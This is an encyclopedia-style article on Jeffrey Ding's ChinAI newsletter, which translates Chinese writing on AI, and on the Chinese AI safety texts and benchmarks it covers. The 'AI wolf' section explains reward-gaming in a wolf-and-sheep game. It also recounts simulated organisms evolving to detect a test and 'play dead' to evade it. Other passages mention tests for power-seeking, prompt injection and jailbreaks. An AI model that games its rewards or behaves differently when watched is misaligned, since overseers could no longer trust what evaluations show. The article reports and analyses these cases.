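# Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI Newsletter and His Yearly Reviews of It

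## What ChinAI is and why it translates

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence. Ding started it in 2018 and sends it out most weeks. A typical issue centres on a feature translation: one Chinese text, such as a magazine article, a white paper or a blog post, which Ding summarises in the newsletter and translates in full in a linked document. (As MacroPolo's *What's Next* records, that think tank ran a separate project also called ChinAI.)

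Ding lived in Shanghai until he was three, when his parents moved to Iowa City for graduate school. He recalled spending three hours every weekend at Chinese school in a dusty apartment basement in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast interview from shortly before the newsletter's third anniversary. He majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa, then studied international relations at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. A new AI governance research group there was advertising for interns and listed Chinese as a preferred skill. Ding joined and began a report on China's AI development. The report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), came out in March 2018 and examined the Chinese government's strategy to lead the world in AI.

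The newsletter grew out of Ding's reading for that report. He kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had looked at, among them a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. He translated parts of the book and emailed them to about ten friends and colleagues, who liked them, and the emails became weekly. In a March 2026 issue of *ChinAI Newsletter* that returned to the subject of issue #10, Ding dated the original to May 2018. At one issue a week, the first would have appeared in about March 2018, the month of the Oxford report. Ding also publishes anniversary issues, and the date of "Year 8 of ChinAI", 6 April 2026, is consistent with a start around then.

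Ding has changed positions several times since then. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, he introduced himself as a graduate student and as China lead for the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, listed him as a doctoral researcher in the same program. By late 2019 he was also a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. He then held fellowships at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, before and after finishing his doctorate. ChinaFile lists his later position as assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding says he researches emerging technologies and international relations there.

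### The argument for translating

The case for the newsletter depends on two premises. The first is that, on many questions about AI in China, the people who know most are Chinese and publish in Chinese. The second is that few of the English speakers who study Chinese AI, report on it or make policy about it can read that work. If both are true, a translation gives readers knowledge that another commentary based on existing English sources would not.

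In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding presents the claim about Chinese authors as a limited bet. It covers only "many of these issues," and he grants that reporters on the ground and specialists with long background knowledge also have important insights. An example he gave McKinsey Global Institute suggests what readers can gain from Chinese authors. He had translated an article about Shuzhilian, a little-known data company in Chengdu, and about using computer vision to inspect knives on a production line. Leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1 percent, while the rate for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland could be as low as 0.2 or 0.3 percent. Ding calls such uses "unsexy AI" and thinks they matter as much as facial recognition, though they will never make a front page. A commentator who read only English would probably have missed the comparison of defect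 rates, which helps explain why Chinese industry wants AI.

The bet is about what people know, but they do not always publish it. A Chinese official, engineer or professor may have good reasons to leave things out, and a translator can only pass on what was published.

Ding uses the term "language asymmetry" for his premise that Chinese readers follow English-language work on AI far more closely than English readers follow Chinese work. As evidence, he observed in a 2019 piece, which the technology news site TechNode adapted from the newsletter, that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments within a day or two. His examples were a report on malicious uses of AI, any breakthrough by the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI, and an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed this speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media, and named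 three outlets he often translated from: xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and jiqizhixin. In a version for *MIT Technology Review*, which The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quoted, he added that most Chinese researchers can read English anyway. English-speaking engineers usually have no such translations of Chinese work and can't read it in the original.

TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) credits Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, with making the same observation years before Ding. Michael Chui, who interviewed Ding for McKinsey Global Institute, had seen Chinese versions of the institute's English publications appear on the social network Weibo well before the institute finished its official translations. These observers were well placed to notice the gap, but none of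 them counted how many texts were translated in each direction, so their reports are much better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

The gap has probably narrowed, too. In the same interview Ding said coverage had improved and other translators had joined in. He mentioned DigiChina, and also CSET, whose reports on China came with 30-page appendices of translated excerpts. He called the asymmetry "the whole bet behind the newsletter" and said "there's no use for me" once it is gone.

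The language barrier remained in 2026. In May of that year, Ding linked in *ChinAI Newsletter* to the third issue of *China AI Bulletin*, a new fortnightly publication that rests on much the same premise. *China AI Bulletin* lists three obstacles to understanding the country's AI: sources are in Chinese, regulation is split across agencies, and there are too many documents for any one person to read. Software can now translate an article in seconds, which helps with the language but hardly with the volume. Somebody who reads Chinese still has to decide which texts are worth an English reader's time and explain who wrote them.

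### How an issue is put together

In 2018 Ding described the newsletter's contents as "writings on AI policy and strategy from Chinese thinkers." Later issues use the looser phrase "Chinese-language musings on AI and related topics," which reflects a change in his interests. He told McKinsey Global Institute that he had at first focused a lot on great-power competition and had since become more curious about how people live with AI systems. One of his favourite translations at the time was about delivery drivers and the algorithms that push them to work faster.

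Issue #184 of ChinAI, the 2022 anniversary issue, belongs to this later phase. Its feature translation is about what it is like to be 35 at a big Chinese technology company.

Ding first chose an article from Caijing ELaw, an account about internet governance on the messaging app WeChat. In a short context note, he explains that the source deserves attention because it belongs to *Caijing*, a business magazine known for critical, investigative reporting. He also links to the Chinese original and explains what prompted the article. Yang Xi, a 38-year-old programmer, had drawn a huge audience with a short video about his negotiated resignation from an internet company.

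The key takeaways come next, in about a page of quotation, paraphrase and explanation. Older programmers hear the joke that it is time to report to the ride-hailing company Didi as a driver. A former head of global recruitment at Huawei describes how few routes lead from middle to senior jobs. Xia Bingqing, a sociologist at East China Normal University who studies this kind of work, says that tasks at the large companies have become as standardised and repetitive as an assembly line. Ding explains that 大厂 (*dachang*), the usual Chinese term for a big technology company, also means "big factory." He then looks beyond the technology industry, noting that civil service recruiters also turn away applicants over 35.

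A link below the takeaways leads to the full translation. Ding has used shared Google documents for the translations since the first year, and in 2018 he thanked the readers who were commenting on them. Anyone who knows both languages can check his work fairly easily by comparing the English with the Chinese. But hurried readers may not reach the evidence behind a takeaway. For example, one takeaway reports that more than 40 percent of employees over 35 who leave large technology companies go to small and medium-sized ones. The figure came from Maimai, a careers networking site. Caijing ELaw repeated it, and Ding picked it out. A reader who stops at the takeaways can't tell whom Maimai counted.

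An issue usually ends with "Four to Forward," a short list of recommended reading, often English-language journalism and research by other people. For the 2022 anniversary, Ding instead listed his four favourite issues of the past year, which ranged from a collection of jokes about AI failures to a white paper on computing power.

Every eight to ten issues, Ding replaces the feature translation with Around the Horn, named after an ESPN sports programme. He previews ten Chinese articles, nearly all from the past week or so, with a few lines on each and a note on the outlet. Readers vote by email or in the comments for the one they want translated in full the following week. In issue #326 of ChinAI, the 21st round, from 2025, the choices included a profile of the founder of a Chinese supplier to Nvidia, a bug in a DeepSeek model that scattered the character 极 ("extreme") through its answers,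 and a factory that makes 100-kilogram blocks of ice during a heatwave. Ding wrote there that these issues "reflect the whole purpose of ChinAI." They also show how he selects articles. He picks the ten and his English-language readers choose among them, so the winner may not be what Chinese readers were arguing about that week.

Ding began to rely on outside contributors after finding that he could not keep up the work alone. In issue #73 of ChinAI (2019), he wrote that severe neck pain the year before had made him realize he could not produce 10,000-word translations every week. An anonymous contributor supplied that issue's main item, a dispatch from the first conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research body that the city government had helped set up. The dispatch was partly reporting, combining translated speeches and slides with the contributor's own notes. Ding's comments, under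 a separate heading, were blunter. He suspected that the academy's contribution to leading-edge research was mostly public relations.

Paying readers fund some of this work. Ding uses what he calls a tipping model, after *The Guardian* and Wikipedia. Everyone gets the same content, and those who can afford a subscription pay voluntarily. In 2019 he said that a good part of the fees went to contributors. Subscribers that year also got a document that sorted all the translations by category, and in Around the Horn a paying reader's vote counts "a little more." Because the content is not behind a paywall, Ding has less reason to chase popular subjects, and in the 2022 anniversary issue he defended "slow news" and topics that do not attract the masses.

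### The Chinese sources

Ding gets most of the texts through WeChat. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* calls the app an arguably essential resource for news of Chinese AI. Of the nine Chinese articles linked in the episode notes for Ding's May 2026 Around the Horn issue, eight were WeChat posts and one was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The *People's Daily*, a state institute, a magazine and a lone blogger can all publish on WeChat, and their posts are evidence of quite different things.

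Ding has translated white papers on AI standards, for which a government body brought universities and companies together to plan how China could gain influence over international rules. Government documents like these are good evidence of what officials want and whom they consult, but weak evidence that the plans will work.

CAICT, the institute whose book started the newsletter, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CSIS's *Translation Category*, a page from another Washington think tank that translates its papers, describes it as a key adviser to the government on science and technology. Two of the ten articles in the 2025 Around the Horn were CAICT reports, one on the data-labelling industry and one on building datasets. The reports are useful for learning which categories and problems policymakers have in mind, but their judgments of how well a policy is going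 are best read with the institute's ties to the ministry in mind.

Technology portals such as Leiphone, QbitAI and jiqizhixin are quick and often technically detailed, and are the place to learn what Chinese developers are talking about. Business magazines are slower and more critical. Their interviews, such as those with 35-year-old programmers, describe what a problem feels like to the people who have it, but don't show how common it is. The Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center has surveyed thousands of Chinese adults about facial recognition and run field tests of how tourist sites use it.

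Company publicity needs the most care. In *ChinAI Newsletter #11*, Ding used texts about a 2017 security fair in Xinjiang, where the facial recognition company Megvii appeared as an official technical partner of a police video laboratory. A company has little reason to invent such a tie, so the text is strong evidence that Megvii wanted the business. It is much weaker evidence of what the equipment could do. Ding warned that it is hard to tell what happens at such fairs.

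It is hard to know how influential the individual thinkers whose essays ChinAI translates are in China. In 2018, a friend sent Ding a long essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding had never heard of Zhao, so he asked a professor of political philosophy, who said that Zhao was very influential and that she often read him. Ding devoted a whole issue to the essay. The professor's answer was a fair reason to translate Zhao, but it didn't show how many people in China shared his worries about AI.

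## What the translated texts on AI safety and ethics say

### Superintelligence

Ding's issue on Zhao's essay is titled *The Bostrom of China?*, after Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Zhao separates the near-term risks of AI from the long-term ones and has four near-term worries: self-driving cars, unemployment, AI alienating people from one another, and AI weapons. He distinguishes the paradox raised by self-driving cars from the trolley problem, in which someone has to choose whom a runaway vehicle kills. In discussing unemployment, he turns to Marx, who he thinks failed to predict high technology.

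Zhao considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, an existential risk, and he proposes baseline conditions for making it safe. People would need practically boundless energy, perhaps from extremely efficient solar power, so that they would not compete with the machines for resources. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys any system that tries to modify its own programming. The world would need a new kind of politics, which Zhao calls *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), after an old Chinese idea of a single order that includes everyone. Readers of Bostrom would have found the energy and the bomb fairly familiar, and the political condition was the one they were least likely to have met in English. They could have objected that a system able to rewrite itself might also be able to disarm the bomb.

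The computer scientist Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University was blunter. He argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI, meaning machines with general intelligence that matches or exceeds our own. Zhao's conditions apply only if somebody builds such a machine, so nobody would need them if every laboratory took Zhou's advice. Zhou works on machine learning himself, so his caution is hard to attribute to a philosopher's distance from the field. Another computer scientist, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, was writing about advanced AI as early as 2015, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Huang later became chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

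In the issue on Zhao, Ding called the idea that nobody in China discusses AI ethics "fiction." One serious essay is enough to refute such a sweeping claim, but it doesn't show that ethical concerns affect what anyone builds.

### Privacy

Ding has also used translations against the claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy. The Nandu center's surveys are the most direct kind of evidence, because the center asked ordinary people about privacy. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, a translated collection of memes about AI failures, is more anecdotal. Several of the memes are about facial recognition. In one, a street display for catching jaywalkers has picked out a face from a bus advertisement. In another, a school's new system has labelled a dog a "stranger." These jokes are at least as much about incompetence as about intrusion, so people who laugh at them may not object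 to facial recognition that works.

A text about AI surveillance in Chinese universities, which Ding translated in May 2026, is more relevant to the claim about privacy. In it, a lecturer describes becoming a "performer" in front of the camera. In February, Ding had translated an article about people who resist AI and post under the hashtag #反ai ("anti-AI"), but the posts pictured in that issue are about AI-generated content, which is a separate complaint. The claim about privacy fails as a generalisation about a whole country, though surveys would be needed to show how many people share the lecturer's discomfort.

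### The AI wolf

In 2021 a badly behaved game-playing program became famous on the Chinese internet. Its designers had set up a game of wolves and sheep and trained an algorithm to steer the wolves. After many rounds of training, a wolf learned to run into a rock and end its life. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* translated an article about it from the technology outlet xinzhiyuan, including the scoring rules:

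- catching a sheep: +10 points
- running into a rock: −1 point
- each second that passes without a catch: −0.1 points

A wolf that runs into a rock after 2 seconds scores −1 − (2 × 0.1) = −1.2, while one that chases sheep for 20 seconds and catches none scores −(20 × 0.1) = −2.0. Because a wolf loses 1 point for dying and 0.1 points for each second, it scores higher by hitting the rock whenever the failed hunt would last more than 10 seconds longer than the run to the rock.

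A wolf that catches one sheep at the end of the 20 seconds scores 10 − 2 = +8. If its chance of a catch is *p*, hunting scores 10*p* − 2 on average, which is better than −1.2 when *p* is above 0.08. With these durations, even a wolf with a one-in-ten chance of catching a sheep should hunt. But an untrained wolf moves almost at random and may well have a lower chance than that, and the algorithm then reinforces the habit of dying quickly.

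Ding calls the system "misspecified" in his subtitle, but one of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said the main fault was too little training. The first sessions ran for 20,000 iterations. When the designers ran more, the wolves eventually learned to catch sheep. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the points favoured suicide for a wolf that couldn't catch sheep and hunting for one that could.

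Many people on Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose their youth second by second, and the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never come. In this comparison, running into the rock stood for *tangping* ("lying flat"), the choice some young people make to stop working overtime and drop out of an overly competitive society.

The story also prompted discussion of AI safety. ChinAI linked to a Zhihu thread that collected 28 cases of AI systems behaving unpredictably. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and deleting it if it outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" until it was over. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that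 sped up their replication, so some still passed.

People had often asked Ding whether anyone in China talks about technical AI safety, and he now had an easy answer: "Yes, and moreover, it's gone viral." Much of what went viral was a joke about overwork, so the Zhihu thread supports his answer better. The thread's digital organisms example comes from American research, which fits his point about language asymmetry.

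### One word for safety and security

The word 安全 (*anquan*) is hard to translate in institutional texts because it covers both "safety" and "security." In English, AI safety usually means preventing a system from doing harm through accident, misuse or goals of its own. Security suggests protection from hackers, or national security. A translator who picks one word gives the text a slant that the Chinese may not have.

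For example, the headline of ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), about a report by the technology company Tencent's think tank, has "Security," but Ding used "Safety" for the same report in the list of links. By 2026 he was writing "safety/security," which is clumsy but avoids choosing between the two words.

The Tencent report covers both what English speakers would call safety and what they would call security. The institute wrote it with a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University and two Tencent teams. Ding devoted a second issue to it, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*. The headline emphasizes a safety topic, value alignment, which is the problem of making a model behave according to human values. On security, the report highlights a list of ten critical vulnerabilities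 in large language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international group of software security specialists. English readers learned from the report that by early 2024 a leading Chinese company and two leading universities were writing about alignment and followed the same vulnerability lists as Western engineers.

### CAICT's safety tests

CAICT published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for language models, in April 2024. Ding (2024) covered them that month in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark*. The institute runs the benchmark with the China AI Industry Alliance, which persuades companies to take part. The first round's topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity," so a state institute was already testing for something like the behaviour that worried Zhao.

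In June 2025, Ding followed up on this benchmark and two others in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that only CAICT had continued its work.

| Benchmark | Developer | Launched | Latest update found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and the China AI Industry Alliance | April 2024 | May 2025 |

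ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* describes SuperCLUE-Safety as having covered "traditional safety, responsible AI, and instruction attacks." SuperCLUE kept updating its other rankings about once a week, so it had not run out of staff or interest in general. Flames tested value alignment in Chinese. Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word, because he might have missed updates and developers can run some of these tests themselves. SuperCLUE had also published a separate security benchmark in December 2024 with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

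CAICT's own rounds of testing seemed to be getting narrower. For the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against attacks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. The next round reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* later gave hallucination rates for fifteen models, which varied widely but were all above 10 percent.

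Ding withdrew the criticism in March 2026, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, after finding a detailed CAICT assessment of how safely fifteen models handle coding. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It released these results in July 2025, after Ding's check, so he may have been a little hard on himself.

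CAICT rated eleven of the fifteen models a medium or high risk. This result is more credible than a good score would have been, because CAICT is a state institute with no obvious motive to embarrass Chinese companies. However, CAICT anonymises most of its results, so they are not very useful to anyone choosing a model.

A longer CAICT research report from November 2025, the feature translation in March, repeats the coding results. It also describes a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, in which 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on "sensitive categories." CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. An unnamed Chinese reasoning model showed a "200% surge" in harmful output when testers tried to induce it. Taken literally, this means that the rate tripled, but the figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Researchers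 at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree sent R1 into a chain of reasoning that it could not stop.

CAICT's November report gave loss of control over AI a medium-low priority, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. That is lower than the 2024 tests for power-seeking might suggest.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July. It would then publicise the results and issue certificates. The tests cover the safety of products including coding models, development platforms and AI smartphones. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay away.

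### The governance report and the industry commitments

In January 2026 Ding split a different CAICT text, a report on AI safety and security governance, across issues #343 and #344. Its four authors have ties to CAICT, the China AI Industry Alliance, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. Ding's main conclusion was that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow global AI governance closely. The report cites Stanford University's AI Index, the vulnerability list that Tencent had used, and a German research center's paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It includes "value alignment lapses" among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models.

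Some of the report's evidence is weaker than its citations suggest. The report warns that criminals could set up KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool shared on the code-hosting site GitHub, in under five minutes, but Ding pointed to an analysis that found the tool technically underwhelming. The report also mentions a chess match that DeepSeek won by persuading ChatGPT that the rules had changed. It calls the game Chinese chess, which Ding thought was a mistake, and he traced the match to a YouTube video. More usefully, the report cites the news platform Jinri Toutiao's own report for 2024, which says the platform blocked over 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content.

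Ding devoted part of the second issue to Chinese companies' promises about safety. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments announced by CAICT. They agreed to set up safety and risk teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, saw a strong similarity between these commitments and those that mostly Western companies had made at an AI summit in Seoul earlier in 2024.

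Western observers disagree about how significant that similarity is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the two countries worry about the same things. In *Import AI 422*, Clark (2025) based this on a Shanghai AI Lab study of about 20 Chinese and Western models. The study's findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The China Media Project objects in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Chinese state means something else by *anquan* and puts its own political security first.

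The objection relies on standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. In one set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as a threat to national unity. Ten of the seventeen companies behind the December commitments had given input on the standards. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's named some, alongside government-sponsored ones.

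The test was small, with only three chatbots and a few questions, but the standards themselves are strong evidence of what the regulator demands. They do not refute Clark, whose evidence is about what researchers at one laboratory chose to study. A company can test whether its model would help build a weapon, also train it to avoid the subject of Taiwan, and call both *anquan*. So when a Chinese company promises to test its models for *anquan*, an English reader cannot tell which kind of testing it means without seeing the questions.

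Ding has some reason to hope that voluntary promises have an effect. In February 2026 he presented his research on how international industry associations helped raise Chinese safety standards in high-risk fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The nuclear association sends operators to review one another's plants. But the AI commitments are much newer, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says other Chinese efforts against catastrophic AI risks have barely begun.

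### Censorship and company practice

Because Chinese authors write under censorship, the arguments they publish are much more informative than the ones they leave out. Zhao's essay shows that a scholar at a state academy could publish on existential risk in 2018. But if ChinAI never carried a Chinese engineer's attack on political filtering, we could infer almost nothing from that about what engineers think of filtering, because few would dare to publish such an attack.

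Official authorship has a similar effect. Four authors with ties to two ministries and their affiliates are unlikely to criticize the ministries' priorities. Their report does show, however, which risks officials are willing to name and which foreign research reaches them.

The texts reveal least about what happens inside companies. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, which draws on the center's own translations, says it is unclear how closely companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models. It also says that China's standards body has become less transparent and often publishes late. CAICT's tests provide evidence beyond companies' own claims, but they measure models, so a risk rating does not show whether a safety team ever delayed a release.

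Zhang Linghan, a law professor in China who heads a university institute on AI governance, described China's regulation of the most advanced AI in an interview that ChinAI recommended in March 2026. According to Ding's account, the regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and their "timely reporting to the government." A newsletter like ChinAI cannot translate those reports.

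## What Ding's anniversary and year-end issues report

In his translations, Ding mostly passes on what Chinese authors think. He states more of his own conclusions in the anniversary issues, each titled "Year N of ChinAI." In 2019 he drew five lessons from the newsletter's first year, and in 2026 he drew eight from its most recent one. In winter he has also translated Chinese reviews of the year in AI, which cover the industry rather than the newsletter.

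### The lessons of the first year

Two of the five lessons were the language asymmetry and the finding that Chinese people care about AI ethics. The other three were about how good Chinese AI was, what the government wanted from it and where it came from.

Ding thought that Western observers "consistently overinflate" Chinese AI capabilities. He blamed sensational journalism, interest groups that exaggerate on purpose, and ignorance of what Chinese companies were doing at the technical level. His main example was Tencent. Li Guofei, a well-known thinker among Chinese investors, interviewed Tencent insiders for an essay and found that the company's algorithms still profiled its users very imprecisely. Departments treated customer data as their private property. The team that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms was outside the WeChat department and could not see its data. Li also thought that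 "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms.

Ding's other example was "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI," an article on Huxiu, a Chinese site for technology news and essays. Its author argued that China's four technology giants had built a top-heavy industry, in which few companies made the chips and deep learning frameworks that the rest of AI depends on. Deep learning frameworks are the software that engineers use to build and train models.

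Li's essay is good evidence about Tencent because insiders can describe a quarrel over data that no outsider would see. But Ding did not compare Western estimates with any measure of what Chinese companies could do. Two critical articles show that some of the praise was wrong, but they are not enough to support the word "consistently".

Ding concluded that the government sees AI as a tool of "social governance," which makes public security a large driver of AI development. In a list of China's top 100 AI companies by the consulting firm Yiou Intelligence, the largest group applied AI to security, though the list doesn't show how much of the industry's money came from that market. Ding named SenseTime alongside Megvii as a facial recognition company involved in the surveillance of Xinjiang, and added that security fairs there helped Chinese companies export surveillance technology to Central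 Asia. He also noted that imperfect recognition, the cost of cameras and a shortage of computing power all limited real-time tracking. Official ambitions have since become much broader. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes a state "AI+ Initiative" that aims to put AI into every sector of the economy.

Ding traced the roots of Chinese AI to Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing that was Microsoft's largest research center outside its headquarters. In twenty years it had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, and over 500 of them were working at large technology companies in China, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Microsoft also gained researchers such as Zhou Ming, who taught at Tsinghua University for eight years before becoming one of the laboratory's first researchers and was still there two decades later. Ding concluded that anyone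 who treats Chinese and American AI as separate national projects will overlook much of how they developed.

When The China Project summarized the five lessons in April 2019, it expected four of them to hold for the rest of the year but doubted this one. The US Commerce Department was considering export controls on emerging technologies. The *Financial Times* had just reported that researchers at the Beijing laboratory had written three papers with colleagues at a Chinese military university.

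### Later anniversaries

In the 2022 issue, Ding named his favourite issues instead of drawing lessons. Issue #144 was the collection of memes about AI failures, and #148 was the story of the AI wolf. Issue #157, *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society*, was about a group on the social network Douban called "Anti-Technology Dependence." The last was #159, a white paper on China's computing power, and Ding wrote that ChinAI would always have room for informative white papers.

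None of the four is about a flagship model or about China overtaking the United States. Three are about AI that goes wrong or people who want less of it. Ding's taste will lead him to a lot of evidence against hype, which matters when weighing his claims that others exaggerate. His readers do share his fondness for white papers. In April 2025, in ChinAI's *New-type AI Storage Research Report*, he wrote that the newsletter "used to be built on white papers" and that he had not properly tackled one for fourteen months. In January 2026, ChinAI readers voted overwhelmingly for CAICT's governance report, which he called "the nerdy white paper".

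In the sixth anniversary issue, *Year 6 of ChinAI (The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership)*, published on 25 March 2024, Ding (2024) discussed his own research on how technological revolutions shift economic power from one country to another. He published an article also titled *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* in *International Studies Quarterly* the same year, and he makes the argument at greater length in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

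"Year 7 of ChinAI" came out on 17 March 2025, during a run of issues about DeepSeek and computing power. The week before, Ding had asked whether Chinese chips could run DeepSeek's models.

In the eighth anniversary issue, published on 6 April 2026, Ding presented eight things he had learned about China's AI ecosystem from a year of the newsletter. The issue links to the one on CAICT's governance report and uses a picture from #311, which was about Alex Wong, an American national security official whom the activist Laura Loomer had called "Chinese." The year's other issues covered engineers who left technology giants to teach at junior colleges, Chinese models that stopped answering questions from the university entrance exam while it was being held, and a three-way race to build an AI "super-app."

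### China's AI year through Chinese eyes

The winter reviews are a different kind of evidence because Chinese authors choose the events. The lightest is issue #250, *LLMs summarize China's 2023 in one word*, in which Ding featured a piece called "Large Models, Please Respond to 2023."

Issue #348, *China's Compute Year in Review*, from early 2026, is much more informative. In it, Ding translated an article by Yilun Liu reviewing more than ten reports on computing power that Leiphone published in 2025. The article begins with the "all-in-one machine," a server sold with a DeepSeek model already installed. Early in 2025 many commentators wrote that hospitals, local governments and the military in China were adopting DeepSeek, but Ding thought few had asked how. The answer was these machines, which were "things of the past" within four months. Some held only distilled models, smaller ones trained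 to imitate the full model. The software was hard to update without new hardware. Many buyers wanted easy publicity, and many companies gave up once they learned they lacked the skills to maintain the system.

Liu also described fraud in renting out computing power. Cloud providers would split a project among themselves, and one that did 20 percent of the work might report 100 percent of the revenue to raise its share price. If several partners did this, the industry's reported revenue could be several times what customers had paid.

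The review was more hopeful about a group of Chinese chip designers nicknamed the "Four Little Dragons." They were competing with Nvidia's 4090, which companies use to run finished models, rather than with the more advanced chips that train frontier models. But Liu's evidence of demand was thin. The project manager of a leasing company said the company would "definitely" use domestic chips, but was still in discussions with a supplier.

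### How the early lessons have aged

DeepSeek was the hardest test of the claim that Westerners overestimate Chinese AI, because Western observers had underestimated the company. In December 2024 it reported training a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, a figure that RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says challenged assumptions about what frontier AI requires. It released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and technology stocks plunged. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that six months before DeepSeek became famous, hardly anyone in the West except "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of it.

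The surprise started an argument about American export controls on advanced chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers short of chips had learned to use them more efficiently. RAND's commentary called for smarter controls. Ding joined in on 3 February with issue #298, "A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls."

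Chinese models stayed near the front afterwards. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) recounts that by the end of 2025, Silicon Valley startups were building on Chinese open models such as Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and agentic tasks, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026). One benchmark win does not make it the better model overall, but nobody could now describe DeepSeek as Li described Tencent. Ding has included this view in his newsletter. One of the texts he translated for his April 2026 issue on DeepSeek's V4 model is titled "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek." Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds the same overconfidence in Washington, where many people believed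 the United States could "lock in" its lead.

Huxiu's complaint about chips and frameworks has held up better. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, says in its overview *Artificial Intelligence* that the country still cannot match the quality of American-designed AI chips and relies on American frameworks. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe an industry working around its shortage of computing power. The number of data centers in China can hide this shortage. In May 2025 Ding recommended an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that China had built hundreds of AI data centers and that many stood unused.

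A narrower lesson is that Westerners have exaggerated some parts of Chinese AI and overlooked others, and that the ignorance of technical detail Ding blamed in 2019 can cause either mistake. It could easily lead someone to overrate Tencent's algorithms, or to underrate DeepSeek because they had never heard of it.

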